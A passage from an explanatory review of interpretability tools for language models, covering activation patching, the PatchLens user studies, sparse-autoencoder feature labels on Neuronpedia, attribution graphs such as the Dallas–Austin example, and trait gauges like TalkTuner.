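2. In the target run, it reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position the software replaces the activation with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

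In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 activation at "Tower". When Lincroft and colleagues use this activation to replace the layer-20 activation at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", the model's prediction changes to "Paris".

The prompts have to be similar because the patch carries over everything in the activation, not just the part about cities. If one prompt were a question and the other a line of verse, a changed answer could have many causes. A J-lens swap is more selective because it exchanges two words and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. However, it depends on the lens having found the right directions for those words.

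### What one patch proves

The result shows that this activation was enough to turn "Rome" into "Paris" in this prompt. Reading the cell could not have shown this causal effect, but the finding covers only this activation and this prompt.

Patching one component can flip the answer even if the model also stores the city in others. Suppose three components each add 1 point for Rome in the Colosseum run and 3 points for Paris in the Eiffel Tower run. Patching any one of them from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run gives 3 points for Paris against 2 for Rome, so the answer flips. Someone who tested only the first component might believe they had found where the model stores the city. Deleting that component from the Colosseum run would still leave 2 points for Rome, and the answer would stay the same. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves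 that whether a component is enough to change an answer is largely separate from whether the model needs it.

Researchers can investigate the second question, what "Paris" depends on, by patching in the other direction. They start with the run that produces "Paris" and replace its activations with those from the other run to see which replacements stop the model from producing it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, lists this as the test of which components must be intact.

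A patch that appears to change nothing is harder to interpret. The model may have the information somewhere else or spread over several activations. The transplanted activation may also not fit its new surroundings, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Or the effect may be too small to change the predicted word. If a patch raised the probability of "Paris" from 1 to 40 per cent while "Rome" stayed at 45, someone who looked only at the predicted word would see no effect. Researchers usually measure the gap between the two tokens' scores instead. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different measures, and different ways of altering the prompt, could lead to different conclusions.

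For these reasons, researchers seldom rely on a single patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) separates exploratory work, which typically patches one component at a time across the whole model, from confirmatory work, which patches many at once to check that a proposed set covers everything the task needs. *From Approximation to Emergence* asks for several kinds of evidence together: patching the proposed components should restore the behaviour, removing them should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effects should carry over to new examples. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) drafts a ten-step checklist for auditors that includes reproducing some of the patches and trying other measures, random seeds and prompts. Even a solid result of this kind may not explain the behaviour, because changing a behaviour is much easier than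 identifying the mechanism behind it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses this distinction.

### Thirteen philosophy students

Before they designed PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran their workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students to see what newcomers could do with the logit lens. The students worked through a programming notebook that ran Llama-3.1-8B, and then they tried a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something that might be interesting.

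One student tested whether gender stereotypes show up in the middle layers with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Another student tested rhyme with a "roses are red" verse and saw near-rhymes from other languages in the middle layers before the model produced a rhyming word.

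The students could not tell whether such findings generalized. The one with the pilot prompt was rightly "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model in general, since a single prompt can't support any. Testing the idea properly would have required many prompts that differed in a controlled way, and most of the students got stuck writing them. One student generated a large set of variants but then had too many graphs to look at.

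Part of the difficulty was that the technique needs a prompt whose continuation is a single predictable token, which ordinary writing seldom provides. If the prompt stops at the end of a sentence, the model predicts punctuation, and if the answer is several tokens long, it predicts a fragment like "co". The student working on rhymes had to revise the prompt because the model first predicted a more common word that didn't rhyme.

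The usual heatmap display did not help either. Ten of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and many struggled to connect the rows and columns to anything in the model. When asked about the technique, several declined to give an opinion or said they trusted it because of the people running the workshop rather than anything in its output. Some students, those who had been most confident at the start, left less confident that they could explain how a language model works. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction because the same students were making competent observations.

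Several students also asked, unprompted, for a way to test whether the model used what the lens displayed. That is why PatchLens includes patching.

### How PatchLens works

PatchLens shows a prompt as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the logit lens's top token, with darker shading for higher probability. Only 8 to 12 layers fit on a screen, so users can fold layers away or show every second one. The models run on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service, so users can choose models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct without installing anything.

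Clicking a cell opens its ten highest-ranked tokens. The grid also marks the earlier positions and layers that could have influenced that cell and dims the rest. To patch, a user drags a cell from one prompt's grid to the same layer of the other's. A third grid then shows the patched run. The inserted cell is blue, cells whose values changed as a result are purple, and cells the patch did not reach are pink. In research software, the same experiment takes several lines of code and usually produces a line plot.

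Lincroft and colleagues designed the guided activities around the difficulties students had. Each unit has a task, an explanation of the concept behind it, and prompts that the activity's author has already tested to make sure they give a readable result, so a learner's first patch should work. This is sensible teaching, but it gives beginners a cleaner picture of the technique than researchers get. Users can also type their own untested prompts at any point.

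Hints appear only on request and become more specific. The first tells the learner what to look at, the next points to particular rows, columns or prompts, and the last is a working setup that the tool can load. An instructor can write new units without programming.

PatchLens explains in plain language, beside each view, what the technique shows and what it doesn't. Lincroft and colleagues reason that users will not connect a warning with a result if they read the warning elsewhere. They concede that they have only partly connected the two for patching. The tool moves one activation between two prompts at a time, and the patched grid itself doesn't show learners how little they can conclude from that.

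Ten more philosophy students tried the first full version of PatchLens. Nine completed a standard usability questionnaire, and their average score was 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The students could operate the controls but needed outside guidance to navigate the tool, so the developers built that guidance into it. Two students lost confidence in PatchLens after a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. The developers fixed that problem but turned down requests for a less crowded grid because they wanted users to see the progression across layers at once.

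### Transformer Explainer

The main study compared PatchLens with the most widely used interactive tool on the subject, *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024). This website runs the smallest GPT-2 in the user's browser and teaches how a transformer is built. It has attracted over 490,000 users.

The display shows tokens as coloured bands that flow from left to right through the parts of the model. Clicking a part opens an animation of its arithmetic. Users can type their own text and move sliders such as temperature, which controls how randomly the next token is chosen, and the probabilities change immediately. In an early evaluation, some users didn't know what to look at first, so the developers added a 20-page guide that highlights the relevant part of the picture at each step. Users later rated the guide the most helpful feature. Unlike in PatchLens, users can't change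 activations on the site.

Cho and colleagues tested the website on 90 people who knew little about generative AI. They randomly assigned each person to the website, a blog post or a video for up to 45 minutes, then gave a seven-question quiz. Website users got 73.3 per cent right, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group rated its own understanding about as highly as the website group did, but scored as low as the blog readers. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative may have led viewers to overestimate their understanding.

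### The comparison with 61 people

Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people online with no formal AI background, randomly assigned them to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, and tested them afterwards.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
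| People who extended one of the tool's examples | 18 | 14 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

PatchLens users scored an average of 1.22 questions lower than Transformer Explainer users on a 13-question test. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from −2.78 to 0.34. That range includes zero, so the tools may teach equally well, but it also includes a lead of two and a half questions for Transformer Explainer, which would matter a good deal on a test this short.

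The study therefore doesn't show that the tools are equal. To show that, researchers would have to choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, say one question either way, and then obtain an interval entirely within those limits. The study's interval extends well past one of them. With 61 people, the study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more. It rules out a PatchLens lead of more than a third of a question, but little else.

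Lincroft and colleagues reran the analysis in several ways, and the Transformer Explainer group scored higher each time. The gap shrank to 0.91 when they dropped a question whose answers all mentioned the model's "weights", a word that PatchLens's tutorial never uses. It shrank to 0.54 when they put back six people they had excluded, mostly for giving inconsistent answers about their AI background. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in AI at the start, but adjusting for differences between the groups left the gap about the same, at 1.28. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't measure how much either group learned.

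The questions covered only what both tools could teach, such as whether a chatbot writes one token at a time and whether "99% sure" in its answer means anything. They didn't cover what a cell in the grid shows or what a patch proves, so the study didn't test whether people who use PatchLens learn to interpret an intervention, which is what PatchLens adds.

The self-ratings are a little worrying. The two groups felt about equally able to explain the material, although PatchLens users answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 67 per cent. With both measures on the same scale, PatchLens users rated themselves above their accuracy on six of nine topics, and Transformer Explainer users on one. The evidence is weak, since most topics had a single question and 15 people gave themselves the same rating on all nine. Still, a tool that shows a model's internals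 in plain words could easily make people overestimate their understanding, much as Cho and colleagues' video seems to have done.

PatchLens users experimented much more than Transformer Explainer users. They ran 211 different prompts of their own, while the Transformer Explainer group ran 27, all but one of which added words to the tool's default sentence. Some of this gap comes from the design, because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt. But PatchLens users also adapted the tutorial's questions with their own content. In one tutorial unit, the user's prompt refers to a favourite colour supposedly mentioned earlier and stops just before naming it. The model can only guess the colour, because it receives nothing besides the prompt. One participant changed the colour to a pet, then wrote a second prompt asking for their mother's name, which they had supposedly told the model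 the day before. The workshop students had struggled to design experiments, and a ready-made form of question seems to help.

PatchLens users also found the session less mentally demanding, the only one of the four measures of experience on which the groups clearly differed. Ten of the 32 PatchLens users rated the mental demand below 7, compared with two of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. In written comments, 45 per cent of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, against about 10 per cent of PatchLens users. PatchLens users more often had trouble with the controls or with reading the grid. One spent a long time on the drag gesture and wrote, "I don't think I got it to work".

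## Feature pages, attribution graphs and their machine-written labels

The logit lens and the J-lens describe an activation in single tokens from the model's vocabulary. Other tools describe it with features, which can stand for things that no single token names, and give each feature a short written label. There are too many features for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Neuronpedia shows these labels on a page for each feature and in attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through the model. The label is the only part a newcomer can read without training, so their understanding of a feature depends heavily on whether its label is right.

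### Splitting an activation into features

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a recognisable meaning. Neurons, the units inside a multilayer perceptron, are not much easier to interpret, because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the features overlap. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, and extracted a large number of interpretable ones from a one-layer transformer.

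A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts an activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, most of it zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, write the two steps as:

*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Training sets the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. The function *f* typically turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is that feature's direction in activation space. An activation in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 numbers. The autoencoders that Li and colleagues use split it into 16,384 features.

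The standard loss, which training tries to make small, has two parts:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*z*<sub>*i*</sub>|

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths, weighted by *λ*. Some versions replace the second part with a cap on the number of active features, such as 32.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalties are 7*λ* and 5*λ*, so training favours the third direction. The subject model may well use the first two directions separately, but the loss does not measure this.

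The loss also does not reward readability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the loss would be just as low if nobody could tell what the directions stood for. A person or a model has to work out their meaning afterwards.

### What a feature page shows

A Neuronpedia page shows the feature's label at the top, followed by the texts that activate the feature most, with the active tokens shaded, and a histogram of how often the feature fires at each strength. For the Gemma features, according to Li and colleagues, Neuronpedia ran 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each through the model and kept samples from different activation levels. The top examples come from the right-hand end of the histogram, but most of a feature's activations are weaker.

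The page also lists the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The software finds these by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction instead of to a whole activation. On Neuronpedia's page for one feature in GPT-2 Small, the promoted tokens include "liness" and "clean", which suggest cleanliness. The suppressed tokens include "yip", "doms" and "CVE", which have no obvious theme. This feature comes from near the start of the model, where the logit lens is least reliable, so both lists are weak evidence of what the feature does.

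Visitors can test a label by typing their own text to see whether the feature fires, or by steering the model, which means turning the feature up or down and reading what the model then writes. An interactive explainer from Google PAIR demonstrates steering with a "cat" feature. The software raises the feature's entry in *z*, rebuilds the activation and puts it back into the model, which continues from there. Because steering is an intervention, it tests whether the feature affects the output as its label suggests.

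Some features have several labels. On the Neuronpedia page for one feature in Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's label is "the impact, the most, the risks", while GPT-5 mini's describes a detector of common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". The two labels are compatible if the feature fires on "the" in "the risks". But a visitor who saw only the first could easily conclude that the model was weighing risks.

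### How a model writes a label and another marks it

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It has four steps:

1. Software runs a large body of text through the subject model and collects the passages that activate the feature most.
2. An explainer model reads these passages, with the activation strengths marked, and writes a short label.
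3. A second model, the simulator, receives the label and other passages without the strengths, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token.
4. The software compares the predictions with the real activations. Their correlation is the label's score.

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that take less, described in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). In *detection*, a model uses the label to pick out the passages in which the feature fires. In *fuzzing*, it uses the label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activated the feature.

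All three scores measure how well a label predicts where a feature fires, but not how well it describes the feature's effects. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores descriptions of those effects separately. For each prompt, it calculates how much a feature or group of features raises or lowers each likely next token. An explainer model describes the pattern, another model predicts the effects from the description, and the score is again a correlation.

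Another reason to look beyond top examples is that people who read highlighted passages tend to look at the highlighted word and its neighbours, but the cause of the activation may lie much earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects could also be distant, since more than half the time, the neuron in the lowest layer that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position in the text.

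### A label that passes the wrong test

In a hypothetical example, a feature fires in 1,000 passages. Dogs bark in 200 of them, including the 20 with the strongest activations. The remaining 800 describe other sudden noises, such as slamming doors and fire alarms. An explainer model given only the top 20 will reasonably label the feature "dogs barking".

A second model then receives this label and ten passages, and predicts which passages the feature fires in. In the table, "silent" passages are randomly chosen ones in which the feature doesn't fire.

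| Passages in the test | Active passages that mention barking | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 strongest and 5 silent | 5 | 10 |
| 5 chosen at random from all 1,000 and 5 silent | 1, on average | 6, on average |

The label gets a perfect score on the passages that activate the feature most strongly, but on a fair sample it scores little better than the 5 expected from guessing. A visitor who typed "the fire alarm went off" and saw the label "dogs barking" light up might think the model associates alarms with dogs.

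The score also depends on which silent passages the testers choose. The label "dogs" would also score ten out of ten in the first row, because random passages rarely mention dogs. A passage about a sleeping dog would show that the label is too broad. So a published score means little unless the reader knows how the testers chose both kinds of passage.

A label can score well on a fair sample and still mislead. Šekrst and Geld relay a warning from the OpenAI researchers that the score doesn't show whether a label describes what a unit responds to or only something correlated with it. If a unit responds to loud noises, and every loud noise in the test texts happens at night, the label "night-time" would predict the unit's activations well but fail on a text about a noisy morning.

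### Misleading labels in practice

In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a problem with judging a neuron by its top examples. The sentences that activated a neuron most in one collection of text could suggest that it represented a simple concept, while the top sentences from another collection suggested something else. Visitors to a feature page normally see examples from only one collection, so they can't tell from the examples whether this has happened.

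Features from sparse autoencoders have also turned out to be vaguer than their labels. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes early excitement about a "God" feature in a very small model. Closer inspection of such features showed that a feature with that label might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. This is a commentator's summary and doesn't report how often such mismatches occur.

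One remedy is to give a neuron several labels and refine them over more than one pass. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts a neuron's activations into groups by meaning and revises each group's explanation against the neuron's actual behaviour. This finds meanings that single-pass labelling misses, but gives the user a longer explanation to read.

The most awkward result concerns correct labels. Heap and colleagues adapted the sanity checks used for image heatmaps to test feature labels. They took Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the weights with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

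For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, but for the smallest, the random versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the test does not give high scores regardless of input.

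This is probably because a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "the", and a label describing it that way will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models tended to fire on just one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as expected if those models had learned something more abstract. A high score is therefore decent evidence that the label describes when the feature fires, but no evidence that training produced the feature or that the model uses it to reach an answer.

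### Do neurons have one meaning after all?

The argument for sparse autoencoders rests partly on the belief that neurons mix unrelated meanings. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who helped establish that belief, rejected most of it in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026.

Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors presented it as a mixture. He now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that fox faces and V-shaped flames activate the neuron and that rounded shapes inhibit it. Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the general pattern, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One language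 neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In *I Can See Everything* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes the essay's figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were unexplained.

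The Hindustan Times reported that Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 and now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70 per cent, based on a random sample of 500. These figures measure different things. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activations for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, which is 1.7 per cent. The old figure therefore counts neurons whose labels passed a numerical test, and a neuron could easily fail that test but still seem to have a single main meaning, which is what the new figure counts.

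Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him. He also doubts that labels for single neurons could ever guarantee a complete picture, because neurons work in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different when it fires with one for socks.

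For someone reading labels, the point about definitions matters most. "V shape" is a good label to the extent that it predicts new cases, and it seems to do so, since the neuron fires for a pool table but not for a snail's shell. "Do it yourself" is a harder case, because no short description of "iy" would lead anyone to expect it. If a neuron with offshoots counts as having one meaning, its label can describe the main function correctly and still miss the offshoot that fired on the user's own text. The essay now seems slightly closer to its critics' view. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports a 30 October revision clarifying that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

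Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and has promised a technical paper. Other evidence favours taking neurons seriously. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations.

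### From Dallas to Austin

A feature page shows one feature across many texts, while an *attribution graph* shows which features contributed to the answer, and to each other, on a single prompt. The usual example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it.

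Researchers first replace the model's multilayer perceptrons with a transcoder, and the result is called the *replacement model*. A transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a perceptron's output rather than its own input, using features that people can inspect. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

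The software then runs the prompt. Each input token, active feature and candidate answer becomes a node. An edge from one node to another records how much the first contributed to the second. If a feature for Texas has a strength of 4, and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", the edge between them has a weight of 2. Most nodes have little influence on the answer, so the software removes them.

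Even a pruned graph is hard to read. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) shows a Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B that has 42 features after heavy pruning, and graphs with lighter pruning had about 585. Researchers therefore look through the examples for each feature and merge features that seem to have the same role into a *supernode* with a name such as "Texas" or "say Austin". The graph looks like reasoning only after this step, when Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas and "capital" lead to Austin.

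Šekrst and Geld stress that this picture is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing the Texas features and substituting California features, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" nodes had represented something else, such as large cities in general, the swap should not have produced the capital of California.

The test also reduces a worry about the replacement model. Researchers accept a transcoder when its outputs match the original's, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. In this test, Claude itself produced "Sacramento", not the transcoder. If the transcoder badly misrepresented Claude, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. Šekrst and Geld think this makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it, because the features the researchers manipulated still belong to the transcoder.

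The chain also omits a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, which exists alongside the two-step route through Texas, according to notes on Anthropic's paper on the blog letter-night. Someone who saw only the chain might expect Claude to fail whenever the middle step is missing, but the shortcut could still produce the answer.

### Letting a model name the nodes

Grouping and naming are slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that a full annotation takes a researcher one to two hours. The project behind *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* began with its author spending several days annotating printouts of the activations in the Dallas graph by hand.

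Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to describe and group features. It describes each feature from five activating texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes named groups based on the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, sorts the remaining features into those groups in batches, and finally merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about five cents for a small graph and about 60 cents for a dense one.

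They compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model reads a group's description and has to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to the group. In another, it has to find the five texts out of ten that activate the group.

| Groups made by | Picking the right feature (chance 10%) | Picking the right texts (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
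| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The feature-picking test exaggerates GPT-5 mini's lead over people, because it compares machine-written descriptions with one another and GPT-5 mini formed its groups from such descriptions. People also consider what a feature does in the graph, which a description drawn from isolated texts may not mention. Picking texts is the better comparison because it depends on what activates the features, and on that test GPT-5 mini and people do equally well.

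Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini produced a group for the right state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed features for the state or country, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Switching off the groups GPT-5 mini had found made the correct answer less probable, and doubling their strength made it more probable.

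But GPT-5 mini also saw the prompt and the three likeliest next tokens of the model being explained, and any capable model can infer Texas from "the capital of the state containing Dallas". A label could therefore reflect GPT-5 mini's inference about how to solve the question rather than what the model being explained computed. The steering results are evidence against this for these 100 questions. On arithmetic, where the right intermediate steps are less obvious, the labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

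Labels based on effects give similar results. Arora and colleagues compared human and machine descriptions of eight groups of neurons from questions like the Dallas one in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The two kinds of description were about equally good at predicting which input words activated a group, with average correlations of 0.779 for the human descriptions and 0.774 for the machine ones. The machine descriptions were better at predicting the group's effect on the output, averaging 0.812 against 0.648. For the group that people called "state", the difference was larger, at 0.810 against 0.477, so a label that accurately describes what activates a group can still be a poor description of its effect. The comparison favours the machine because Arora and colleagues kept the best-scoring of several machine descriptions, and it covers only eight groups.

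### What a reader takes on trust

Neuronpedia lets anyone type a prompt and get an attribution graph. Nobody has run the Sacramento test on a visitor's own prompt, so the visitor has much less evidence for judging the graph than readers of the Dallas study had.

If such a graph shows "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" in a row, a visitor who believes it has to assume that the replacement model works like the original inside and doesn't merely give the same answers. They also have to assume that pruning removed nothing important, that each group's members have the same role, and that every label holds for this prompt, which may be nothing like the top examples used to write it. If each of the three labels had a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time.

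The method Arora and colleagues use to build attribution graphs doesn't trace contributions through the part of attention that determines which earlier words the model draws on. The resulting graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there.

Readers may also draw an untested explanation from a graph. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, used another model to narrow them down to ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text mentions no water, and further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, which may be right, but "North Fork" is a common name for a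 river, so a simple association between the words would also activate river features. Suppressing those features and checking what the model writes next would help to decide between the two explanations. Patel and colleagues treat such graphs as a way to generate hypotheses.

### Searching for features in plain language

Each layer has tens of thousands of features, so users need a way to find the relevant ones. On Neuronpedia they can type a phrase, and the site returns features whose labels have a similar meaning. A wrong label can therefore also make a feature harder to find. In the invented example, someone who searched for "alarms" would not find the feature labelled "dogs barking", although alarms often activate it. Users can avoid this problem by entering a passage instead. The model processes the passage, and the site lists the features that fired most strongly, still with their labels.

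ConceptViz, which Li and colleagues built on Neuronpedia's data, guides users to features that match a concept and lets them test those features. A user types a concept, and the tool helps refine the wording, since "interest" could refer to a loan or a hobby. It then shows which layers' autoencoders match the concept best and draws their features as a map with the relevant regions highlighted. After choosing a feature, the user can enter new sentences to see whether it fires, and steer it to see whether the output changes as expected. These two tests are the most valuable steps, because GPT-4o-mini writes the initial labels from top-activating texts, and the labels have the weaknesses of that method.

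SemanticLens offers semantic search and steering for models that handle images and text. In *X-SYS*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) use it to show how to engineer such a tool. The tool has to respond within about a second, or users lose their train of thought, so the developers do the slow computation in advance. It should also record which model version produced each explanation. Labarta and colleagues expect developers to have full access to a system's internals and end users to receive a curated selection. This is practical, but someone else then decides which features and labels an end user sees, and the user is less likely to come across an example that contradicts a label.

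There is little evidence about users. Li and colleagues designed ConceptViz for experts on language models and conclude from two usage scenarios and a user study that it streamlines the discovery and validation of features. Experts know that a label is a guess and go on to test it. A more useful study for end users would mix some wrong labels in with the right ones and count how many people notice.

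## Gauges that show a chatbot's traits during a conversation

Designers of trait gauges first choose a label, such as "empathy", and then look for a direction in activation space that matches it. Feature pages are made in the opposite order, by labeling a direction that an autoencoder has already found. A gauge shows how far the chatbot's current activation lies along the chosen direction. Users see a few familiar words with a level for each, which is much easier to read than a grid of tokens or a graph of features. So far, researchers have learned more about how people respond to these gauges than about whether the readings are accurate.

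### From contrasting prompts to a score

A chatbot's system prompt is the set of instructions it receives before a conversation starts. To build a direction for empathy, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used pairs of system prompts that ask for opposite behaviour. One prompt in their example asks for compassion and genuine care. Its opposite asks for "detachment, focusing only on facts" and tells the model to treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. The procedure has four steps:

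1. A language model writes five such pairs for each trait, and 40 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as how to support a friend who has just lost their job.
2. The subject model answers every question under every prompt, which gives 400 replies, and the software stores the activations.
3. Another language model rates how strongly each reply expresses the trait, and the software discards replies that don't match their prompt.
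4. The software averages the activations of the remaining replies, separately for the two kinds of prompt, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is the trait direction, *v*.

To take a reading, the software records the activation *a* at the last token before the chatbot replies and computes a score:

*s* = *a*·*v* / ‖*v*‖²

Here *a*·*v* is the same multiply-and-add step that the logit lens uses to score a token, and ‖*v*‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *v*. The score is available before the chatbot writes anything, so it predicts the reply rather than measuring it.

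Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The activations average (5, 4) for the empathetic replies and (1, 1) for the unempathetic ones, so *v* is (4, 3) and ‖*v*‖² is 16 + 9 = 25. If the activation *a* after a user's message is (3, 1), then *a*·*v* is 12 + 3 = 15 and the score is 15/25 = 0.6.

A score of 0.6 could be high for one trait and ordinary for another. The software therefore finds the highest and lowest scores the model reaches when prompts push the trait to its extremes. It divides positive scores by the highest and negative scores by the lowest. If the highest empathy score is 1.2, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and the chart shows an "empathetic" wedge at half its full length and no "unempathetic" wedge. If the lowest score is −0.4, a score of −0.1 gives an "unempathetic" wedge at a quarter of its full length.

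The label switches at zero, but zero is not necessarily neutral. In this example, the average unempathetic reply scores (4 + 3) / 25 = 0.28, and the point halfway between the two groups scores 0.78. The activation that scored 0.6 is therefore closer to the unempathetic average, although the chart labels it "empathetic". Designers could avoid this by subtracting the halfway point first, but the published formula does not include that step. How much this matters in a real model depends on where its activations lie.

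### TalkTuner

An earlier gauge, TalkTuner, displayed what a chatbot had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it around LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model, and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that each learn a direction, rather than subtracting averages. They trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users of a known type. To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and applies the probe to the activation at its last token. The best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on synthetic conversations held back from training.

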